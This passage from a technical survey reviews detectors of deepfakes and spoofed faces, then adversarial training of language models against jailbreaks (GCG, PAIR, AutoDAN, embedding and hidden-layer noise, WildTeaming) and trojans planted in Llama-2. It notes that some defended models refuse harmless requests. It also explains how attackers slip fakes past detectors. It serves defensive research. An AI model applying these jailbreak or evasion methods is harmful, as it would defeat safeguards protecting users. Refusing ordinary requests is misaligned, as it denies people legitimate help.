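where F is the pixel from the new face and G is the pixel from the background. The "X-ray" of the picture is 4M(1 − M). It is 0 wherever a pixel comes from only one image, and it reaches 1 along the seam, where M is 0.5. The detector learns to draw this outline and then uses it to decide whether the picture is fake.

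Face X-ray can be trained without face-swap software, because a blend of two real people's faces also has a seam. When these blends were the only fakes in its training data, it had an AUC of 98.5% on FaceForensics++, a collection of videos forged by four programs. Xception reached 95.9% when trained on the same blends, compared with 75% to 83% when trained on forgeries from just one of the four programs. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training data.

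### Blending a face with itself

Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, made the training forgeries harder to spot by using a single photograph for both sides of the blend:

1. Make two copies of a genuine frame, called the source and the target. Slightly change the color, brightness or sharpness of one of them, chosen at random.
2. Resize the source and shift it a little, so that the facial features no longer line up exactly.
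3. Draw a mask around the face, distort its outline, blur its edge, and multiply it by a random strength from 0.25 to 1.
4. Blend the source into the target through the mask.

Suppose a patch of cheek has a brightness of 120 in the source and 100 in the target. At full strength, the forgery has a brightness of 120 inside the mask, 100 outside it, and 110 halfway across the seam. The target, with any color change it received, serves as the genuine example. A color change alone therefore doesn't reveal the fake, so the detector has to find a mismatch between the face and its surroundings.

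Shiohara and Yamasaki trained the same network on both kinds of blend, made from the genuine videos in FaceForensics++, and tested it on other collections of deepfakes. The table shows AUC.

| Test videos | Two people blended | One face blended with itself | Both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celeb-DF | 69.4% | 93.2% | 89.4% |
| DeepFakeDetection | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| DFDC | 66.6% | 72.4% | 71.9% |
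| DFDC preview | 68.7% | 86.2% | 82.9% |
| FFIW | 85.7% | 84.8% | 83.5% |

Self-blending greatly improved detection on Celeb-DF but made almost no difference on two of the other sets. Shiohara and Yamasaki suggest that blends of two people are sometimes so crude that a detector learns little from them. Poor matching between the faces explains only a small part of the gap on Celeb-DF, since choosing from the 20 best-matched faces instead of the best 100 raised the AUC there by two points. Adding the color and sharpness changes to the two-person blends raised the AUC to 79.0%, so much of the remaining gain probably comes from using the same face twice.

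### Faces without a seam

A picture generated entirely by a program has no seam for a detector to find. Shiohara and Yamasaki's detector reached an AUC of only 69.1% on faces from StyleGAN, which generates complete portraits.

Compression can produce an equally poor score even when the seam is present. Face X-ray's AUC on FaceForensics++ fell to 87.4% with light compression and 61.6% with heavy compression, which discards the fine noise that reveals the seam. The low scores on DFDC may have a similar cause, because many of its videos are compressed, scaled down or noisy.

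The missing seam matters more now that anyone can generate an entire video from a written description. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 genuine clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and made 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent video generators. They tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 75.6% to 94.3% on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of swapped and animated faces, but from 44.0% to 69.7% on the fully generated clips. The study doesn't test self-blended training, but a detector that looks for seams would find little to detect in these clips.

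Shykula and colleagues checked whether the clips still contained usable evidence by retraining the best detector on official statements, using fakes from one generator at a time. They then tested it on casual videos and studio interviews. The table shows AUC for four commercial generators and the mean over all ten test settings, which include the training generator.

| Fakes used in training | Grok Imagine | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Mean |
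| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5% | 71.0% | 76.6% | 88.3% | 76.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8% | 69.9% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5% | 50.6% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 72.3% |

Training on fakes from HunyuanVideo, which anyone can download, made the detector very good at catching fakes from three commercial generators it had never seen. So the evidence in the commercial clips had survived compression, and the original detector missed it because it had learned to detect something else. But training on HunyuanVideo didn't help against Kling, and a detector trained on LTX did worse on average than one trained on the old face swaps. Modern fakes are better training data than older ones only if they share a trace with the attacker's generator, and a defender can't tell whether they do from a generator's release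 date.

People can't fill this gap. Volunteers recognized only 52.6% of the generated clips as fake. For clips from one version of LTX, they recognized 25.2%, about the same as the 24.0% of genuine clips they wrongly called fake. Three of the detectors had AUCs of about 80% or more on those clips, so a video can look real to people and still contain traces that software can find.

### Imitating prints and screens

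An attacker can also fool a face-recognition system by holding a printed photograph or a phone screen up to the camera. *Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2024) imitates the visible side effects of these attacks by editing pictures of live faces. It randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue to simulate prints, which distort color. To simulate screens, it adds moiré, the rippling pattern that appears when a camera photographs a grid of pixels.

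Their moiré edit mixes each pixel with another from the same picture, 80% to 20%. To find the other pixel, the program rotates the original position around the center by an angle equal to its distance from the center times a small random number. If that number is 0.005, a pixel 100 pixels from the center gets mixed with one 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) further around the circle. The rotation increases with distance, which creates the ripples.

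For digital forgeries, they used a version of self-blending. They then trained detectors without any examples of one broad class of attack and tested them on that class. The average error in the table is the mean of the two error rates before it.

| Class left out of training | Simulated clues | Attacks accepted | Live faces rejected | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prints and screens | None | 76.03% | 0.06% | 38.05% |
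| Prints and screens | Color changes | 4.74% | 2.51% | 3.62% |
| Prints and screens | Moiré | 11.07% | 1.28% | 6.18% |
| Prints and screens | Both | 2.55% | 0.09% | 1.32% |
| Digital attacks | None | 88.59% | 0.11% | 44.35% |
| Digital attacks | Self-blending | 1.73% | 1.58% | 1.65% |
| Digital attacks | Random noise | 71.60% | 1.93% | 36.77% |
| Digital attacks | Self-blending and noise | 44.0% | 1.08% | 22.57% |

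These are among the largest improvements from any stand-in attack, but the attacks were new only to the detector. He et al. knew what the attacks looked like and chose the edits to match, even though they left examples out of the training data. When the training data already included every class, the simulated clues reduced the average error only from 0.23% to 0.20%.

The random noise was meant to imitate adversarial attacks, which add noise calculated to mislead a face-recognition system. It was a poor imitation, and adding it to self-blending raised the average error from 1.65% to 22.57%. It is surprising that self-blending alone did so well, because half of the twelve digital methods in the dataset are adversarial attacks, which need no blending. Perhaps the fakes in this dataset share some other processing that the detector picked up. If so, it might do worse on adversarial attacks from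 other sources.

This test did not include three-dimensional masks, so its results are not evidence that these edits would help a detector catch one. The edits imitate moiré from screens and color distortion from printers, and a silicone mask produces neither. A defender would need a different stand-in for masks, and the look of silicone under changing light is probably much harder to imitate by editing a flat photograph. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) reuses the same simulated clues in a model that also checks identity, so it too lacks a stand-in for masks.

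### Rebuilding genuine pictures

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate a compressed version of a picture and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, made training fakes by passing 179,257 genuine pictures through such a model's encoder and decoder, without generating anything new. This is the image counterpart of passing genuine speech through a vocoder. Each copy has the same content and size as its original, and the main difference is the trace left by the decoder.

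An earlier detector had trained on fakes that were all 256 by 256 pixels, while many of its genuine pictures were larger. It learned to associate the effects of shrinking with genuine pictures, so an attacker could shrink a fake to get it past the detector. The detector trained on rebuilt pictures was much less sensitive to size because its fakes and genuine pictures had matching sizes.

The next table shows what share of pictures the better of Rajan and colleagues' two versions classified correctly. The edits were random compression, resizing, blurring and color changes.

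| Pictures | Unedited | Edited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion | 99.6% | 88.1% |
| Playground | 99.5% | 76.4% |
| Midjourney | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| Kandinsky | 99.6% | 68.6% |
| FLUX | 25.9% | Not tested |

The detector failed on FLUX even though nobody had edited the pictures, so the trace it relied on was probably never there. FLUX's decoder works from 16 channels of compressed data, while most versions of Stable Diffusion use four. On Kandinsky, the detector caught nearly every unedited picture, so the trace was present, but edits hid it in almost a third of them even though training had included similar edits. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the method and likewise found that it works on generators with the same autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) and performs poorly on others.

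Rebuilding can also leave a false clue. Some of the genuine pictures had marks from the WebP file format that their rebuilt copies lacked, so the detector learned to treat those marks as a sign of a genuine picture. Saving a fake as a heavily compressed WebP file could then get it past the detector, since the compression added these misleading marks as well as removing the real trace.

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found a more widespread false clue. Genuine photographs have usually lost fine detail to JPEG compression, and the decoder puts some back, so the copies look sharper than the originals. They removed this difference by replacing the finest detail in each copy with that of the original, then mixing some of the original's pixels into the copy. These steps raised the share of FLUX pictures their detector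 caught from 64% to 87%. The training copies came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so FLUX's pictures must share some trace with them. When a detector misses fakes, they may still contain a trace that it hasn't learned to use.

### Other families of generators

Detectors trained on one decoder's copies do worst on generators that work differently, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family that turns random numbers directly into a picture. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a second kind of matched fake in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. They shrank each genuine picture to a quarter of its width and height, then restored it with SRGAN, a GAN that sharpens small images. The table shows the average of the accuracies on genuine and fake pictures.

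| Matched fakes | Pretrained network | GANs | Diffusion models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | DINOv2, large | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Autoencoder and SRGAN | DINOv2, large | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| Autoencoder | DINOv3, large | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Autoencoder and SRGAN | DINOv3, large | 94.1% | 95.1% |

The second kind of fake improved accuracy on GANs by 17 points with the older network. Switching to a newer pretrained network improved it by almost as much, without any new fakes. As with speech and ordinary image distortions, a better pretrained network can make up for much of the limited variety in the simplified attacks used for training.

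Variety helps only if the fakes leave different traces. Chen and colleagues combined copies from three similar autoencoders and did slightly worse than with the best one alone. Li and colleagues found that training on a mix of their two kinds of fake worked worse than training a separate detector on each and then learning to combine them. They attribute this to conflicting updates, but their measurements support that explanation only weakly. The updates from the two kinds of fake were almost unrelated on average, and they pointed in opposing directions in only 14 of 50 batches.

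### Pictures and videos from the internet

According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Detectors trained on matched fakes have since done much better on still images. The table shows Li and colleagues' results on three collections from the internet. C2P-CLIP, an older detector, was trained on ordinary GAN fakes.

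| Detector | Chameleon | SynthWildx | WildRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C2P-CLIP | 51.1% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| Autoencoder copies, DINOv2 | 82.4% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Autoencoder copies, largest DINOv3 | 93.3% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| Autoencoder and SRGAN copies, largest DINOv3 | 93.5% | 92.2% | 95.9% |

These collections are somewhat old. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) describes WildRF as pictures posted on Reddit, X and Facebook between 2017 and 2024, which its makers found through hashtags such as #midjourney and #nofilter. High scores on WildRF show that a detector can handle the platforms' compression, but not that it can catch pictures from generators released since then. Small differences in scores also mean little, because Chen and colleagues report 74.3% on Chameleon and 95.1% on WildRF for the detector in the table's second row.

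Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores on Chameleon to heavy editing of its genuine pictures. The editing can't have removed all the evidence, since a larger network raised accuracy from 82.4% to 93.3%. They also noticed that ordinary smartphone photographs can contain traces like those in generated images, probably because phones use AI to enhance them. A detector that looks for a decoder's trace may therefore mistake genuine photographs for generated ones. Neural codecs cause the same problem for speech detectors.

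Video detectors are further behind. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated what happens to a clip as it spreads online by recompressing it, halving its width and height, cutting it to eight frames a second and adding a news badge. Conventional detectors were already weak on the original clips. As the changes accumulated, multimodal language models fine-tuned as detectors labeled more of the clips as real. Because the comparison uses the same clips before and after processing, these additional errors come from the processing, not from an unfamiliar generator.

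## Can noise inside a language model stand in for jailbreak prompts?

If a model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, an attacker could add any of about 10<sup>90</sup> strings of 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, far too many to test during training.

A common way to search for such a suffix is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). At each step, it uses the model's gradients to pick out token swaps that might help, runs the model on 512 candidates and keeps the best one. A full attack takes hundreds of thousands of runs. R2D2, an early method for adversarial training of language models, shortened the search to five steps per training update. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that one update still took 1,568 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 3.2 seconds for their substitute, which used batches a quarter of the size.

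The substitute, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds noise to the words' embeddings without changing the words. Ten small steps of gradient descent adjust the noise to make a harmful answer as likely as possible.

### What the model learns from the noise

Each harmful request x in the training data comes with a refusal y and the beginning of a harmful answer ŷ. A second data set contains ordinary prompts u with good answers v. If E(x) is the list of embeddings for the request, and p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model gives to an answer, then CAT solves the following problem (leaving out the weights on the terms):

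$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

Here δ* is the noise that makes ŷ most likely while moving each token's embedding by at most ε. The first term rewards refusal under attack, and the second penalizes the harmful answer. The last term trains the model to keep answering ordinary prompts, and CAT uses seven ordinary prompts for every harmful request.

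The second term has no lower limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate training, and the model then stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore flattened the first two terms beyond a cut-off.

Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary prompts. It compares the model with its original version and aims for a fixed gap between refusal and harmful answer. With their usual setting, the target is for the odds of refusal over the harmful answer, under attack, to be e<sup>2</sup> (about 7.4) times the original model's odds without an attack. Going past the target raises the loss again, so training doesn't push the model to refuse ever more strongly.

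The noise can produce embeddings that lie between those of two words, which no typed prompt can do. But *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that anyone with full access to an open model can alter its embeddings directly. CAT offers little protection against that attacker. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the noise, it broke every model they had trained.

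### From embedding noise to text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests using attacks that work on real text. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The last column shows the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG succeeds | AutoDAN succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
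| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Embedding noise | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

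Training with embedding noise protected the models well against suffixes, although their training included none. The results against PAIR varied much more, and CAT made no difference on Phi-3-mini. The noise itself was necessary, since GCG's success rate changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points (one request out of 40) when Xhonneux and colleagues ran similar training without it on Gemma and Phi-3-mini.

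R2D2 refused most of the harmless requests, including "Tell me a story". The harmful requests in its training data are commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse commands. If someone asked politely, it would tell a story, but it would also answer a harmful request.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, repeated CAT on six models and used a stricter test of its effect on ordinary answers. Another language model compared each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. A win rate of 50% means equal quality.

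| Model | GCG success, before and after CAT | PAIR success, before and after CAT | Win rate, before and after CAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% and 12.6% | 64.4% and 7.8% | 76.9% and 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% and 7.4% | 56.0% and 12.2% | 91.0% and 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% and 23.6% | 24.2% and 13.4% | 86.7% and 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% and 3.4% | 41.8% and 5.0% | 86.0% and 45.7% |
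| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% and 20.6% | 46.2% and 15.2% | 91.1% and 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% and 18.0% | 21.0% and 4.4% | 64.0% and 41.8% |

CAT helped against both attacks on every model, but four of the six became worse than Davinci003 at ordinary tasks. Mistral is the clearest case. PAIR succeeded 77.5% of the time in the first study, where the model stayed useful, but rarely succeeded in this one, where the model was barely useful. The comparison is loose because the studies used different versions of Mistral and somewhat different settings, but it suggests that an attack success rate means little unless the same study reports what the model can still do.

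Fu and Wang also tried to explain why noise in the embeddings helps against changes to the text. They studied a much simpler model, a single linear attention layer that sees N solved examples of a regression problem and has to predict one more answer. During training, noise moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. The attacker then changes the last M examples themselves, by up to ρ each. They prove that the model's expected error under attack is at most of the order of

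$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+\text{constant}$$

The σ<sub>i</sub> are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε makes the fraction smaller, so more noise in the embeddings gives a better guarantee against changes to the input.

The theorem does link the two kinds of attack, but it doesn't distinguish a model that resists attacks from one that has stopped being useful. In the formula for the trained model, a very large ε pushes every prediction toward zero if the embedding matrix stays the same. An attacker can't mislead a model that predicts nearly zero whatever examples it is given, and the constant in the bound is large enough to allow the errors such a model makes.

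The bound also gets worse when some singular values are very large or very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for uneven singular values. With this version, Vicuna's win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but the PAIR attack's success rate doubled to 16.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell to 29.7%. It is doubtful that the penalty caused the gains, because the new version also cut the weight of the adversarial part of the loss to one-fifth, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

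### Noise in deeper layers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the noise from the embeddings to a hidden layer. If f is the part of the network up to that layer and g is the rest, latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

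Casper and colleagues propose that hidden layers represent concepts more directly than the input does, so a small shift in those layers might trigger a failure that would take a long search to find with real text. Some of the shifted states can't come from any input, and the researchers hope these extra states will cover failures nobody has found yet.

The evidence was strongest for images. The image tests used a ResNet-50 and 18 of the distortions collected by Kaufmann and colleagues, and compared methods by the area under the curve of ordinary against robust accuracy. LAT improved this area 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. Most checkpoints trained on pixel changes were less robust to the distortions than the original network. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage over embedding noise was only 1.1%.

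Casper and colleagues also planted trojans in Llama-2-7B. Trojans are trigger words that make a model give a preset response. They then trained the model on clean text with noise. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding noise on one data set and worse on another. In some runs, every kind of noise made the trojans more entrenched. The study includes no jailbreaks. The researchers also found LAT hard to configure, partly because nobody knows what a given amount of noise in a hidden layer means.

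Their simulated attacker only tries to spoil good answers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the attacker search for noise that produces a particular harmful answer, as in CAT. They perturbed four layers at once, only at the prompt's positions, and also added noise to the embeddings. To preserve ordinary behavior, they penalized Llama-3-8B for departing from its original predictions on harmless conversations.

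| Test on Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct requests succeed | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
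| MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The noise improved on refusal training against every attack that still worked, and slightly lowered exam scores. But refusal training alone provided most of the protection, except against PAIR, where it made the model slightly more vulnerable. The experiment on Llama-3 doesn't separate hidden-layer noise from embedding noise. On Llama-2, where Sheshadri and colleagues did separate them, adding hidden-layer noise gave the best robustness on average. Untargeted noise did about as well as targeted noise against some attacks and much worse against others.

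All the success rates in this table may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of the automatic grader's results by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks graded as successful had failed. However, they also found ways to jailbreak the model themselves.

### Paraphrases with noise on top

Adding noise to a request covers only inputs close to that request. *MixAT* (2025) has a language model rewrite the requests in half of the training batches, each in one of 40 persuasive styles, and leaves the other half as they are. It then adds embedding noise to the requests in every batch.

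The next table compares several ways of training Zephyr-7B. Under "Any attack", a harmful request counts as a failure if at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeded on it. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse.

| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
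| Original | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding noise (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Hidden-layer noise (LAT) | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases and noise, separately | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
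| Noise on top of paraphrases (MixAT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes added | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on paraphrases protects the model against rewritten requests but leaves it exposed to suffixes, while training on noise does roughly the opposite. Most of the benefit comes from training on both. Composing them helped a little more than alternating between them on both models. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 25.0% of requests with composing and 37.5% with alternating. With 40 test requests, that is a difference of five requests, and the difference on the other model was three.

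MixAT did not train on PAIR, but PAIR rewrites requests, as MixAT's training attacks do, so the good result against it shows only modest generalization. GCG is a better test. Against it, MixAT did no better than training with noise alone on Zephyr and did worse on Llama-3-8B, where GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time against MixAT and 7.5% against noise-only training. Generating attacks against the current model during training mattered more. Preparing them all in advance on the original Llama-3-8B raised the share of requests on which some attack succeeded from 25.0% to 52.5%.

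MixAT appears to make larger models very robust, but it also makes them refuse many harmless requests. At least one attack succeeded on 15.0% of harmful requests for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 7.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The two models answered only 40.4% and 47.2% of harmless requests, down from about 99% before the training. None of the studies covered here trained a model larger than 32 billion parameters or newer than Qwen2.5, which came out in 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how the method would work on today's best systems.

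The study also tested the LAT version of Llama-3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. At least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests, compared with 67.5% for a copy retrained with the published code. The released model answered 63.6% of XSTest prompts, compared with 99.8% of its makers' own harmless requests.

PAIR's results varied even more between laboratories. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a success rate of 60% against R2D2 and 10% against their own Zephyr model. *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5% for the released versions of the same models, which reverses the ranking. GCG gave identical results in both studies, 0% and 5%. PAIR relies on a second language model, so its results probably depend heavily on which model the researchers use and how they instruct it. A single PAIR score is therefore weak evidence that one defense is better than another.

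Training with noise also saves less money in practice than the number of model passes would suggest. R2D2 needs about 700 times as many passes as CAT (the figure of 299 is for CAPO), but *MixAT* estimates that training Zephyr costs $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT, $11 with MixAT and $8 with LAT. Counting passes ignores batching, which lets a GPU process many candidate suffixes at once. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar gap, with their method using over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Adding a few real suffixes to MixAT raised its cost to $80, which a developer might well accept for the lower attack success rate.

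### Short suffixes and long ones

If a developer does train on real suffixes, short ones take less time to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that short ones are enough. In their theory, a model trained on suffixes of length M<sub>train</sub> and attacked with suffixes of length M<sub>test</sub> has an error of at most the order of

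$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4$$

where d is the size of each example and N is the length of the original prompt. To keep the last term constant, the training length has to grow only with the square root of the attack length. A developer who trains on suffixes of 10 tokens and then faces attacks four times as long would need 20 tokens.

The theorem applies to the same kind of linear attention layer that Fu and Wang later used. It assumes that the suffixes aren't much longer than the prompt and that the attacker can change each added example by an amount that grows with √d. It also concerns a simplified training loss that is always at least as large as the real one. The first two terms don't depend on the suffixes, so the bound may be loose even when the last term is tiny.

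Fu and colleagues then trained five real models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced GCG's success rate by at least 30% at every test length. For Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes. GCG's success rate correlated with √M<sub>test</sub>/M<sub>train</sub> on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7.

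That correlation only weakly supports the square root itself. Longer attacks succeed more often and longer training suffixes help the defense, so many other formulas that combine the two lengths would also correlate with attack success. The practical finding doesn't depend on the exact formula. It resembles the result for malware detectors, where training on files enlarged by 1% helped against files enlarged by 5%.

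The benefit of training on longer suffixes was less consistent for attacks other than GCG. With two other suffix attacks, the correlation appeared on only some of the models. Against PAIR, which adds no suffix, training on 5-token suffixes reduced the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 84% to 53%, while training on 50-token suffixes reduced it to 55%. Training on longer suffixes prepares a model for stronger versions of the same kind of attack, but helps little more than training on short ones when the attack works differently.

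### How a real prompt can fall outside the noise

Embedding noise could turn any prompt into any other prompt of the same length if its limit were large enough, but the limits in use are far smaller. For Mistral, Xhonneux and colleagues set the limit, ε, to 0.05 of the average length of an embedding. If two embeddings have length 1 and are perpendicular, the distance between them is √2, or about 28 times that limit. Under that assumption, the noise can't turn even one word into another. CAT still works against suffixes, so the model must have learned something more general than how to resist the prompts that noise can produce, perhaps to keep refusing when its internal state drifts toward compliance.

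Xhonneux and colleagues found that raising the limit on noise made their models more robust but less useful. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) removed the limit and restricted only the number of steps in the search. The size of the noise then depends on the search, and a weak search could leave dangerous directions unexplored. More steps aren't always necessary, though. On Gemma, training with a single step reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps.

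A change of wording is harder to defend against than a larger change. Adversarially trained models may resist an elaborate suffix but still answer a harmful request that has been translated or put in the past tense. When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased their harmful requests politely, 15% succeeded against Mistral trained with CAT. Against Gemma, CAPO training raised the success rate of these requests from 5% to 10%, a difference of only two requests if the set had 40.

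Hu and colleagues describe this as two errors. One comes from failing to find the worst noise around each training prompt, and the other from having too few kinds of prompt. Better noise reduces only the first error. To reduce the second, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any position. They gave the model the beginning of a harmful answer and had it write 1,000 prompts that might come before that answer. They kept the 16 most effective prompts for each type of harm, 1,600 in all, and applied embedding noise to those.

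They report that their model is considerably more robust than models trained with CAT, LAT or MixAT. One of the test attacks writes prompts using the same method as the training, so that part of the test favors their model. They also prove that if the loss never exceeds M, and the generated prompts differ from natural ones by at most τ on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), then the loss on the two differs by at most 2Mτ. With M = 1 and τ = 0.1, a model with a loss of 0.2 on generated prompts would have a loss of at most 0.4 on natural ones. But τ is hard to measure, because that would require knowing how likely people are to write each possible harmful prompt.

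## Do defenses trained on generated attack text stop new jailbreaks?

Embedding noise can't expose a model to new kinds of prompts, so a defender may also have a language model write attack text for training. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) did this using tactics that ordinary people had already tried on chatbots.

### Tactics mined from conversations

They started with two public collections of chatbot conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request from its disguise in every prompt and labeled the tactics in the disguise, including any that weren't on the list. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt. Merging tactics with similar definitions left 5,688 distinct tactics.

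The researchers composed each attack by drawing two to seven tactics at random and having a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two filters discarded rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful.

The finished data set has 262,000 examples of four kinds: plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples plus 50,000 of each kind, then repeated the training with some kinds left out. The first three columns of results show attack success rates. The human-written templates come from a separate collection.

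| Safety data in training | Plain harmful requests | Composed attacks | Human-written templates | Harmless disguised requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

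The 1.7% success rate is weak evidence about new attacks, because the same procedure produced the training and test prompts. The human-written templates are a better test, although some of the mined conversations probably contain similar ones. The templates' success rate fell from 66% to 14%. All these tests used fixed prompts, so nobody adapted an attack to the trained model.

Leaving out the harmless examples made the model refuse more than half of the harmless disguised requests. It also raised the success rate of the human-written templates from 14.0% to 36.7%. A model that sees only harmful requests in disguise can learn to refuse the disguise itself, and a new disguise then gets past it. Adding harmless requests in the same disguises makes the model judge the underlying request, which the attacker has to keep in any disguise. Detectors of fake speech and images similarly benefited from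 fakes that closely matched genuine examples.

In a smaller version of the experiment, just 2,000 safety examples greatly improved safety, but the model needed up to 60,000 to respond appropriately to more than 95% of the harmful and harmless test prompts. The full training had little effect on the model's general ability.

### Classifiers that guard the model

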